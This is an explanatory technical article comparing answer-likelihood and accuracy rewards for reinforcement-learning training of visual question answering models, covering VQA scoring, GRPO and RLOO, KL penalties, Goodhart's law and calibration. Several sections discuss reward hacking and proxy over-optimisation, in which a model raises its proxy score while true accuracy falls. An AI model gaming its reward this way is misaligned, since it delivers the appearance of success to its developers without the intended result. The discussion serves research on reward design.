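# Answer likelihood versus task accuracy as training rewards, and when a proxy departs from its target

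## What do answer likelihood and accuracy measure, and why train on a proxy?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image or a video. Developers often train models for it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a score chosen by the developer rates each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more common. An accuracy score measures whether the model's answer is right. A likelihood score measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answer, the one the dataset stores as correct, regardless of the answer the model produced. Accuracy is closer to what the developer wants, but likelihood takes less computation and gives some information on every attempt. Whether likelihood can safely stand in for accuracy is part of an older question about what happens to a measure once people optimise it.

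### Scoring an answer about a picture

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its standard form in *VQA*. Their dataset pairs roughly 250,000 images with 760,000 questions, such as "What is the mustache made of?" Ten people answered each question, because people looking at the same picture often disagree. Hugging Face's programming tutorial *Visual Question Answering* works through one item from the dataset, a photograph of a skater with a crowd behind him and the question "Where is he looking?" The recorded answers include "down", "at table", "table" and "skateboard".

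Agrawal and colleagues score an answer by counting how many of the ten annotators gave the same one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Three matches earn full credit and one match earns a third. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, changes number words to digits and removes articles and punctuation. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official code applies the formula to every possible group of nine of the ten annotators and averages the results. This keeps machine scores comparable with human ones, because a human annotator's answer can only be compared with the other nine.

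For example, one annotator gave the answer "at table". Nine of the ten groups include that person and yield 1/3, and the remaining group yields 0. The average is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, which matches the weight stored in the dataset. "Down" has a weight of 1.0, which requires at least four matching annotators under the averaged formula (three give 0.9).

The match has to be exact. When the tutorial ran BLIP-2, a general image-and-text model, on the photograph, it generated "He is looking at the crowd", which would score zero, as would "He is looking down". Agrawal and colleagues accepted this strictness because softer measures of word similarity tend to group words like "left" and "right", and because 89% of the answers in their data are a single word. *StaR-KVQA* (2025), a method for questions that need knowledge beyond the picture, still uses this formula. For multiple-choice questions with one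 correct option, accuracy is usually the share of questions the model gets right.

### The probability of an answer

A model of this kind writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a reference answer $a^\star$ with tokens $a^\star_1, a^\star_2, \dots$ and an input $x$ (the image and the question):

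$$\log P(a^\star \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(a^\star_t \mid x,\ a^\star_1, \dots, a^\star_{t-1})$$

Suppose the reference answer is "at table" and each word is one token. The model assigns probability 0.2 to "at" as the first token and 0.5 to "table" after "at". The whole answer has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its log-likelihood is ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30. (Many systems also count the token that ends the answer, which this example omits.) An answer with probability 1 would have a log-likelihood of 0, and less likely answers have lower values. Each extra token adds zero or a negative number, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Some methods compensate by dividing by the number of tokens, which here gives −1.15 per token.

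Likelihood measures how much probability the model gives the reference answer, so computing it doesn't require the model to answer the question. Accuracy depends on the output the model generates. The same model might give "down" a probability of 0.6 as the first token. It would then produce "down" under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most likely next token.

The likelihood of the reference answer equals the model's expected accuracy when only one string counts as correct and the model samples its answer from its own distribution. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that a reward equal to this probability has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for a correct sampled answer and 0 otherwise. The equality fails if the reward is the logarithm of the probability, if the model decodes greedily, if several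 human answers earn credit, or if the probability comes from another model. Practical VQA training usually involves at least one of these.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The reward is the number it is trained to increase. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' work, the policy writes a chain of thought (reasoning text before the answer), and the reward is the probability, or log-probability, that the same policy then gives to the reference answer.

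The policy being trained can be a different model from the one that answers. In *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small selector to pick a few frames, typically 8 or 32, from a long video. A much larger model with fixed weights, called a frozen scorer, receives those frames and the question. The selector's reward is the log-likelihood that the scorer assigns to the reference answer. The selector's policy is a distribution over sets of frames, and it can raise its reward only by changing which frames the scorer receives.

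The target is the behaviour or outcome the designer wants, which here is correct answers about the picture. A proxy reward is a measurable score that training uses in place of the target. Likelihood is a proxy for accuracy, and accuracy itself only approximates being right, as the zero for "He is looking down" suggests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the general reason for using a proxy: what people want from a model is expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

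Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the target. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while the target falls. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, including Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, but the difference is useful because a model can hack its reward on some questions while improving on enough others that its overall accuracy still rises.

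The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting distribution. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting one and $\beta$ the price per unit of movement. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the log ratio between their new and old probabilities. If a model begins undecided between "down" and "table" at 50% each and training moves it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the move is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.037 to the expected reward. Chang and colleagues use as their starting distribution a selector that has already learned from human labels of important frames,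 so the penalty holds the policy near choices that people would find sensible.

### Goodhart's law

The worry that a proxy will stop working under optimisation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper that Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. Central banks were then trying to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to target whichever measure of money had so far tracked national income most steadily. In a first-person account reproduced on the blog page *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led Goodhart to write that any pattern seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control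 purposes". In the same account, Goodhart describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper theory behind it.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, illustrates the point with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would get nowhere, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on nobody using it as a lever. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" there means the thing people aim at, which in machine learning would be the proxy.)

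### Why designers use a proxy anyway

Accuracy may provide no training signal on a hard question. Many current training methods, including the one Chang and colleagues use, sample a group of attempts at the same question and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero and equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often. A model with a 1% chance of success that makes eight attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. Log-likelihood still ranks the failed attempts, because a set of frames or a line of reasoning that gives the reference answer a log-likelihood of −2.3 scores above one that gives it −4.1. Researchers call the all-or-nothing signal sparse and the graded one dense. Both Chang and colleagues and *GeneralThinker* (2026), a method for training reasoning on text, give sparsity as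 a reason for using likelihood instead.

The logarithm matters because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, a reward equal to the plain probability also produces no learning when the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. If that probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the plain-probability reward increases by less than 0.01, while the log-probability reward increases by 4.6.

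Measuring accuracy also requires a way to check answers. String matching works when answers are one or two words long, but the VQA formula needs several human answers to every question, and *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the time and money needed to collect them as a significant limitation. String matching doesn't work for long explanations or written proofs, since two correct proofs will almost never match word for word. A log-likelihood reward needs one reference answer and no checker, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues could use the same reward for short mathematical answers and long free-form ones.

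Scoring a reference answer also takes less computation than generating an answer, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can score all the tokens of a reference answer in a single pass. *GeneralThinker* keeps the model's reasoning, replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer, feeds the text back in and adds up the log-probabilities of the reference tokens. This saves computation only on the answer. The model still has to generate its reasoning token by token, and the reasoning is often longer than the answer.

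### An imperfect proxy and a harmful one

Quick statements of Goodhart's law tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a proxy sometimes differs from its target. The second is that optimising the proxy makes the target worse. The first is true of nearly every proxy and does not imply the second.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple case where they come apart. Let the proxy equal the target plus random noise that is independent of it, with both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the average target value is then

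$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \mu_T + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_N^2}\,(s - \mu_S)$$

where $T$ is the target, $N$ the noise and $S = T + N$ the proxy score, and where $\mu$ stands for an average and $\sigma^2$ for a variance. If target and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, and each extra point of proxy brings half a point of target on average. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, however hard one optimises, and yet the target never goes down. An imperfect proxy can even be the better thing to train on, if the accurate measure is so sparse that the model learns nothing from it.

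The same paper also reports real harm from optimising a proxy. In its experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, smaller reward models were trained to imitate it, and a language model was then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce that fall, so the smaller models' errors must have had some other structure. Performance does not always fall under heavy optimisation, which Aouad and colleagues describe as liable to make it "plateau or degrade".

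In theoretical work from 2022, summarised by Aouad and colleagues, Joar Skalse and co-workers call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the target. They found that, trivial cases aside, this holds only when proxy and target rank all policies in the same order. For almost any imperfect proxy, then, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the target. Whether training produces such a change depends on where the policy starts, how far it moves and what kind of errors the proxy makes. An experiment therefore has to track accuracy while training raises likelihood, because finding questions on which the two disagree doesn't show whether training will lower accuracy.

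## How does each reward change the model during training?

Developers usually train models on accuracy and likelihood rewards with the same policy gradient methods, so they can swap one reward for the other without changing most of the training code. The swap does change how much each attempt alters the model's weights and how much the model learns from hard questions.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

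*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the procedure to four steps. The program picks a question, samples several answers from the current model, turns each answer's score into a weight, and then trains the model on the sampled answers, with each counting in proportion to its weight. This makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

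The mathematics behind this dates from an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. If the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces an output $z$ and the reward $R(z)$ does not itself depend on the weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

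The right-hand side requires only the score of each sampled output, not how that score would vary with the weights, so a string-matching program can supply the score.

Raw scores make a noisy training signal. If two attempts score 10 and 11, the update pushes towards both because both scores are positive. Subtracting the group average of 10.5 gives −0.5 and +0.5, so the update favours the better attempt and discourages the worse one. This adjusted score is called the attempt's advantage. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the attempt. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1, adding the same amount to every output's score doesn't change the gradient on average.

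REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) meets that condition by comparing each of $G$ attempts with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project, compares each attempt with the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

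$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Including the attempt in its own average makes little difference, because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight. The division has a larger effect. It gives the advantages the same spread on every question, however close together the raw rewards were.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. *DAPO* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which the update divides an output's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and clips that ratio. Chang and colleagues sample eight frame selections per question, train on each group three times and clip at 20%. Once a good selection is 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled, that batch stops raising its probability. The KL penalty applies to the total distance from the starting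 policy.

### The reward formulas

In the formulas below, $x$ is the question with its image or video, $z$ is the reasoning the model writes before answering, $a$ is its answer, and $a^\star$ is the reference answer, which has $\lvert a^\star \rvert$ tokens. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the reference answer is "at table", its two tokens have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and the model answers "down".

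| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if $a = a^\star$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Probability | $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | 0.10 |
| Average probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star \rvert} \sum_t \pi_\theta(a^\star_t \mid x, z, a^\star_{<t})$ | 0.35 |
| Log-likelihood | $\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | −2.30 |
| Length-averaged log-likelihood | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | −1.15 |

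Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced the average-probability reward in *RLPR*. They found that multiplying token probabilities made the reward too sensitive to single words. Their example is a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first token's probability rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. An unexpected synonym therefore lowers an attempt's reward much less with averaging.

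Averaging token probabilities can also rank two attempts differently from the probability of the whole answer. Token probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.60, and three probabilities of 0.5 average 0.50, yet the model is about fifteen times as likely to write the whole answer in the second case. This matters because the first token often determines which answer the model will write, making the later tokens easy to predict.

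Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets when the model skips the reasoning, and they clip the result between 0 and 1. The no-reasoning score is the same for every attempt at a question, so comparing each attempt with the group average would remove it anyway. Clipping does change the comparison, because all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than no reasoning gets the same reward of 0.

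Dividing a log-likelihood by the length of the reference answer does not change how attempts at the same question rank, because they all share that answer. It only gives questions with long answers less weight, and GRPO removes this effect when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The remaining formula scores a whole group together. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call their method JEPO, for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation, and its multi-sample version uses

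$$R(z_1, \dots, z_G) = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm because a model's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the average over its possible lines of reasoning. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower number and can change which model looks better. For example, if a model's reasoning leads to a probability of 0.01 half the time and 0.19 the other half, its overall chance is 0.10 and its average log-likelihood is −3.13. A model whose reasoning always leads to 0.05 has a higher average log-likelihood, −3.00, although it succeeds half as often. JEPO's reward approaches the logarithm of the overall chance as the group grows. JEPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the reward computed without that attempt from the full group's reward.

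### Why the probability reward equals expected accuracy

Suppose the model has finished its reasoning $z$ and samples an answer, and that only an exact match with $a^\star$ earns 1. The expected reward is a sum over every possible answer, and all but one of its terms are zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^\star\}\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\, \mathbf{1}\{a = a^\star\} = \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

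Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, base their method, VeriFree, on this identity. They also prove that the probability reward gives a gradient estimate with no more variance than the accuracy reward, and usually less, because it removes the randomness in choosing the answer, though not in choosing the reasoning. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.1 after some reasoning, the accuracy reward is 1 in a tenth of samples and 0 in the rest, whereas the probability reward is always 0.1.

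Because of this identity, the likelihood reward has the same faults as exact matching. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a reference answer of 8/5. Their reward treats any probability the model puts on "1.6", which is equally correct, as probability on a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in answer checking, describes a trade-off in which VeriFree avoids the wrong answers that a model-based checker might accept but rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers would fix the problem exactly, but Tang and colleagues point out that listing them takes a lot of work, when it is possible at all.

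### Two gradients

When the policy supplies its own likelihood score, the reward depends on the weights, and the REINFORCE formula needs an extra term. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[R_\theta(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[R_\theta(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\right]$$

The part with $\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the reinforcement term, which makes the model more likely to write reasoning that scores well. The part with $\nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)$ makes the reference answer more likely to follow the reasoning already written, which raises that reasoning's score.

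For the log-likelihood reward, substitution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right]$$

The added term is now ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, with a weight of 1 for every attempt at every question. Tang and colleagues note that if the model writes no reasoning, only this term remains and the method becomes standard fine-tuning on question-answer pairs.

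For the probability reward, the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so the probability comes out as a common factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right)\right]$$

This factor is why training on the plain probability changes the model so little on very hard questions. When the probability is 0.0001, the factor shrinks both terms to a ten-thousandth of their size. Subtracting a group average doesn't help, because the differences between such small rewards are just as small. The log-likelihood reward still trains the model on the reference answer at full strength.

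Zhou and colleagues think this practice can do damage. In their example, the reasoning ends with 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. The supervised term in the log-likelihood gradient trains the model to write "6" directly after an argument for 7, which could teach it to disregard its own reasoning. Under the probability reward, the term almost disappears because the model gives "6" a low probability after that argument. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not isolate the effect in an experiment. But a rule that ignores the reference answer whenever the model gives it a low probability also ignores it when the model has the most to learn.

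Two methods that use a log-likelihood reward can train a model quite differently, because developers adjust the supervised term or drop it. Tang and colleagues multiply it by a coefficient, which they set between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers and near 1 for long ones such as proofs. They also divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and 1, because log-likelihoods range much more widely than rewards of 0 or 1. *GeneralThinker* treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so it has no supervised term.

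### Four selections of frames

The difference between accuracy and likelihood is easiest to see in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose a selector proposes four sets of frames from a video, and a fixed model answers the question from each set. The reference answer gets probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, but some wrong answer is more probable in every case, so all four answers are wrong under greedy decoding. The last two columns show GRPO advantages.

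| Probability of reference answer | Accuracy reward | Log-likelihood reward | Advantage from log-likelihood | Advantage from probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −3.91 | −1.42 | −1.06 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −3.00 | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −2.30 | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −1.61 | +1.29 | +1.57 |

The accuracy rewards are all equal, so the selector learns nothing from them. If the answering model sampled its answers instead, at least one of the four would be right about 33% of the time. The selector could learn from those cases, although the correct answer would sometimes come from the selection that had a 2% chance of producing one.

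Both likelihood rewards rank the four selections in the same order, because a logarithm always rises with its argument, but they space them differently. Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the log-likelihood reward as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.20, since each step doubles the probability. The probability reward increases twice as much in the second step as in the first. It therefore pushes the model more strongly toward the best selection, while the log-likelihood reward pushes it more strongly away from the worst.

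The two rewards can rank attempts identically and still push the same attempt in opposite directions. If the best selection's probability is changed from 0.20 to 0.40, the average probability rises to 0.14, which leaves the selection with probability 0.10 below average. Its log-likelihood of −2.30 is still above the new average log-likelihood of −2.53. Training would therefore make that selection less common if the reward is probability and more common if it is log-likelihood.

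If all four original probabilities are divided by 100, the gaps between the log-likelihoods stay the same, but the gaps between the probabilities become 100 times smaller. The probability reward's signal then nearly vanishes under RLOO, which Zhou and colleagues use for the reinforcement term. GRPO restores it by dividing by the standard deviation, apart from the effect of a small constant that most programs add to avoid dividing by zero. So the claim that the model learns nothing from a probability reward on hard questions depends partly on the algorithm. For the supervised term, the claim holds with either algorithm, because the group comparison doesn't rescale that term.

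### Which questions count most

A training set contains many questions, and the model's limited capacity means that progress on one may come at the expense of another. Let $p$ be the model's overall chance of answering a given question correctly. Training on expected accuracy follows the gradient of $p$, and training on log-likelihood follows the gradient of $\log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p$$

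*RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on each question, which is 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a weight of 100 under log-likelihood, and one that it gets right half the time has a weight of 2. (With reasoning, this weighting belongs to the logarithm of the overall chance, the quantity that JEPO approximates, and only loosely to the average of separate log-likelihoods.)

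GRPO with accuracy rewards falls between the two on hard questions. Davis and Recht show that, with large groups, it approximately maximises the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$, which gives each question a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a question with a 50% success rate and about 10 at either 1% or 99%, so GRPO also gives extra weight to questions that the model has nearly mastered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this extra weight on questions with little variation in reward as one of GRPO's biases.

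*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the connection from a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Ordinary accuracy training keeps only the $k = 1$ term, while log-likelihood also includes the terms for two, three and more attempts. Those later terms matter most when success is rare. The paper's method, MaxRL, includes more of the series by sampling more attempts. It divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average reward by that average, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation.

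MaxRL uses accuracy rewards but keeps one advantage of log-likelihood, which is that it gives hard questions nearly as much weight as log-likelihood would. It lacks a second advantage, because it skips questions on which every attempt in the group fails and learns nothing from them. Davis and Recht make the same point about the whole family of methods, arguing that no refinement of the policy gradient will help if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer. A likelihood reward avoids this problem because the developer already has a correct reference answer, and the program can measure how close each attempt came to it.

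Whether hard questions should get more weight is a separate question. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm or the arcsine to plain $p$. A model flexible enough to answer every question with certainty would reach the same optimum under all three. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

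### Whose likelihood?

Most of the formulas so far use the policy's own probability for the reference answer, including those from Zhou, Tang, Yu, Kwiatkowski and their colleagues, and from *GeneralThinker*. The scoring therefore changes as training changes the model.

Chang and colleagues take the score from a frozen scorer instead. Their selector rates every candidate frame, then randomly draws frames one at a time without replacement, favoring higher-rated ones, until it has enough. At one candidate per second, a five-minute video has 300 frames and about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ possible sets of eight, so training can only sample from them. The scorer's log-likelihood for the reference answer does not depend on the selector's weights, so $\nabla_\theta R$ is zero, only the reinforcement term remains, and no model is trained to write the reference answer.

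Chang and colleagues also work out where their objective leads. With $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ as the starting selector and $\beta$ as the price of the KL penalty, the best possible distribution over frame sets is

$$q^*(z) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(z)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

When $R$ is a log-likelihood, the exponential becomes the answer's probability raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is 5 in Chang and colleagues' setup, where $\beta$ is 0.2. Suppose two sets of frames start out equally likely and give the reference answer probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The better set ends up 32 times as likely as the other, compared with 1.65 times if the reward is the plain probability and $\beta$ is the same. The trained selector will not match these figures exactly, because they describe the objective as written, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation changes the effective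 $\beta$ from question to question.

*Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a video-generation model in a similar way. A vision-language model is given the generated video and questions about it, such as five yes-or-no questions whose reference answers are all "Yes". The reward is the average log-probability of those reference answers. The program also records the answers the vision-language model would have predicted, but only for monitoring.

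A scorer can also learn alongside the policy. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) study games in which a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to reconstruct the object from the message. Both train on the log-likelihood that the listener assigns to the true object. The speaker learns by policy gradient and the listener by supervised training, so each of the two terms of the log-likelihood gradient updates a different network.

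A confidence reward doesn't use a reference answer. It scores the probability the policy assigns to its own output, for example $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$ for the answer $a$ that the model has just produced. In the photograph example, "down" has a probability of 0.6 and "at table" has 0.1, so "down" earns the higher reward whether or not it is correct. Kwiatkowski and colleagues distinguish such rewards from those based on a reference answer. They cite theoretical work by Audrey Huang and colleagues, which found that a model rewarding itself can sharpen what it already knows but cannot gain new information.

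## Can likelihood rise while accuracy falls?

A model can assign more probability to the correct answers on average and still get fewer questions right. The table shows four imaginary models answering the same ten questions. Each question has one correct answer, a single token long, so greedy decoding always produces the model's most likely answer.

| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Mean log-likelihood |
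|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 on all ten, with the best wrong answer at 0.35 | 100% | 40% | −0.92 |
| B | 0.95 on eight; 0.30 on two, where a wrong answer has 0.60 | 80% | 82% | −0.28 |
| C | 0.99 on nine; 0.0001 on one | 90% | 89% | −0.93 |
| D | 0.50 on all ten, with the rest spread thinly over many wrong answers | 100% | 50% | −0.69 |

Training that turned model A into model B would raise the mean log-likelihood from −0.92 to −0.28 but lower greedy accuracy from 100% to 80%. Sampled accuracy, measured by drawing answers at random from the model's distribution, would double. Training that turned C into D would raise both log-likelihood and greedy accuracy but lower sampled accuracy from 89% to 50%.

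Greedy accuracy depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than every wrong answer, but the likelihood of the correct answer doesn't include that comparison. The two measures can therefore disagree on a single question. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.35 to 0.55, likelihood improves but the model's answer becomes wrong.

On a single question with one correct answer, sampled accuracy equals the probability of that answer, so it rises and falls with likelihood. The two measures rank C and D differently because they average over questions in different ways. Sampled accuracy is the ordinary average of the ten probabilities. Mean log-likelihood is the logarithm of their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, which a single tiny probability can greatly reduce. Model C's ordinary average is 0.89 and its geometric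 mean is 0.39.

İrsoy (2019), in *On Expected Accuracy*, suggests that the logarithm can work against greedy accuracy because it gives more weight to gains at low probabilities. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds less to the log-likelihood than a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, but it is more likely to change which answer is most probable.

Likelihood and accuracy can disagree only so far. If the correct answer has more than half the probability, greedy decoding will choose it, so on every greedy mistake the correct answer's log-likelihood is −0.69 or lower. The greedy error rate therefore can't exceed the negative mean log-likelihood divided by 0.69. This ceiling is 41% for model B, whose actual error rate is 20%. For model A the ceiling is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A mean log-likelihood of −0.07 would guarantee about 90% accuracy. Likelihood is thus a safe guide to accuracy when the model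 is already nearly perfect, but a much weaker one on the hard questions for which developers most want a graded signal.

### True probabilities and top choices

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probabilities earns the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement scores as well. Log-likelihood is strictly proper. If $p$ is the true distribution of answers to a question and $q$ is the model's, then

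$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[\log q(a)] = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the answers vary and does not depend on the model. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so only the true probabilities reach the maximum. Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *PACMAN*, set this beside the optimum for sampled accuracy, which puts all the probability on the most common answer. Greedy accuracy has many optima, because any model with the right top choice earns full marks.

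The difference matters when people disagree about an answer, as VQA annotators often do. Suppose 70% of people would answer "down" and 30% "table", one person's answer is the reference, and the model divides its probability between these two answers.

| Model's probability for "down" | Expected log-likelihood | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.69 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.70 | −0.61 | 58% | 70% |
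| 0.99 | −1.39 | 70% | 70% |

If training moved the model from 0.99 to 0.70, its likelihood would improve, its sampled accuracy would fall by twelve points, and its greedy answers would stay the same.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, where a calibrated model gets 80 right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Model B has eight answers at 0.95, all right, and two at 0.60, both wrong, so its error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Model A has better greedy accuracy but is much worse calibrated, because it is always right with a confidence of 0.40, which gives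 an error of 0.60.

A model that assigns the true probabilities is calibrated, but a calibrated model needn't be accurate. One that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 is right a quarter of the time, as its confidence implies. Guo and colleagues also recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's raw scores by one constant. This can raise the likelihood considerably without changing any greedy answers, because it doesn't change the order of the options.

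### When the best likelihood gives the lowest error

Developers of classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, have long trained on likelihood and reported accuracy. They usually write the training objective as log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the mean log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Error is a poor training objective because a small change in the model's weights doesn't affect it unless an answer flips. Statisticians call log loss a surrogate for error and have worked out when minimising the surrogate also minimises error.

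In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) gave the standard answer for two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. The loss depends on the margin $\alpha = y f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right. Log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\alpha})$. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever one label is more likely than the other, every score that predicts the less likely label has a worse expected loss than the best score. (This property of the loss is separate from the calibration of a model's probabilities.) A convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope at a margin of zero. Log loss is convex and has a slope of −1/2 there, so it is classification-calibrated.

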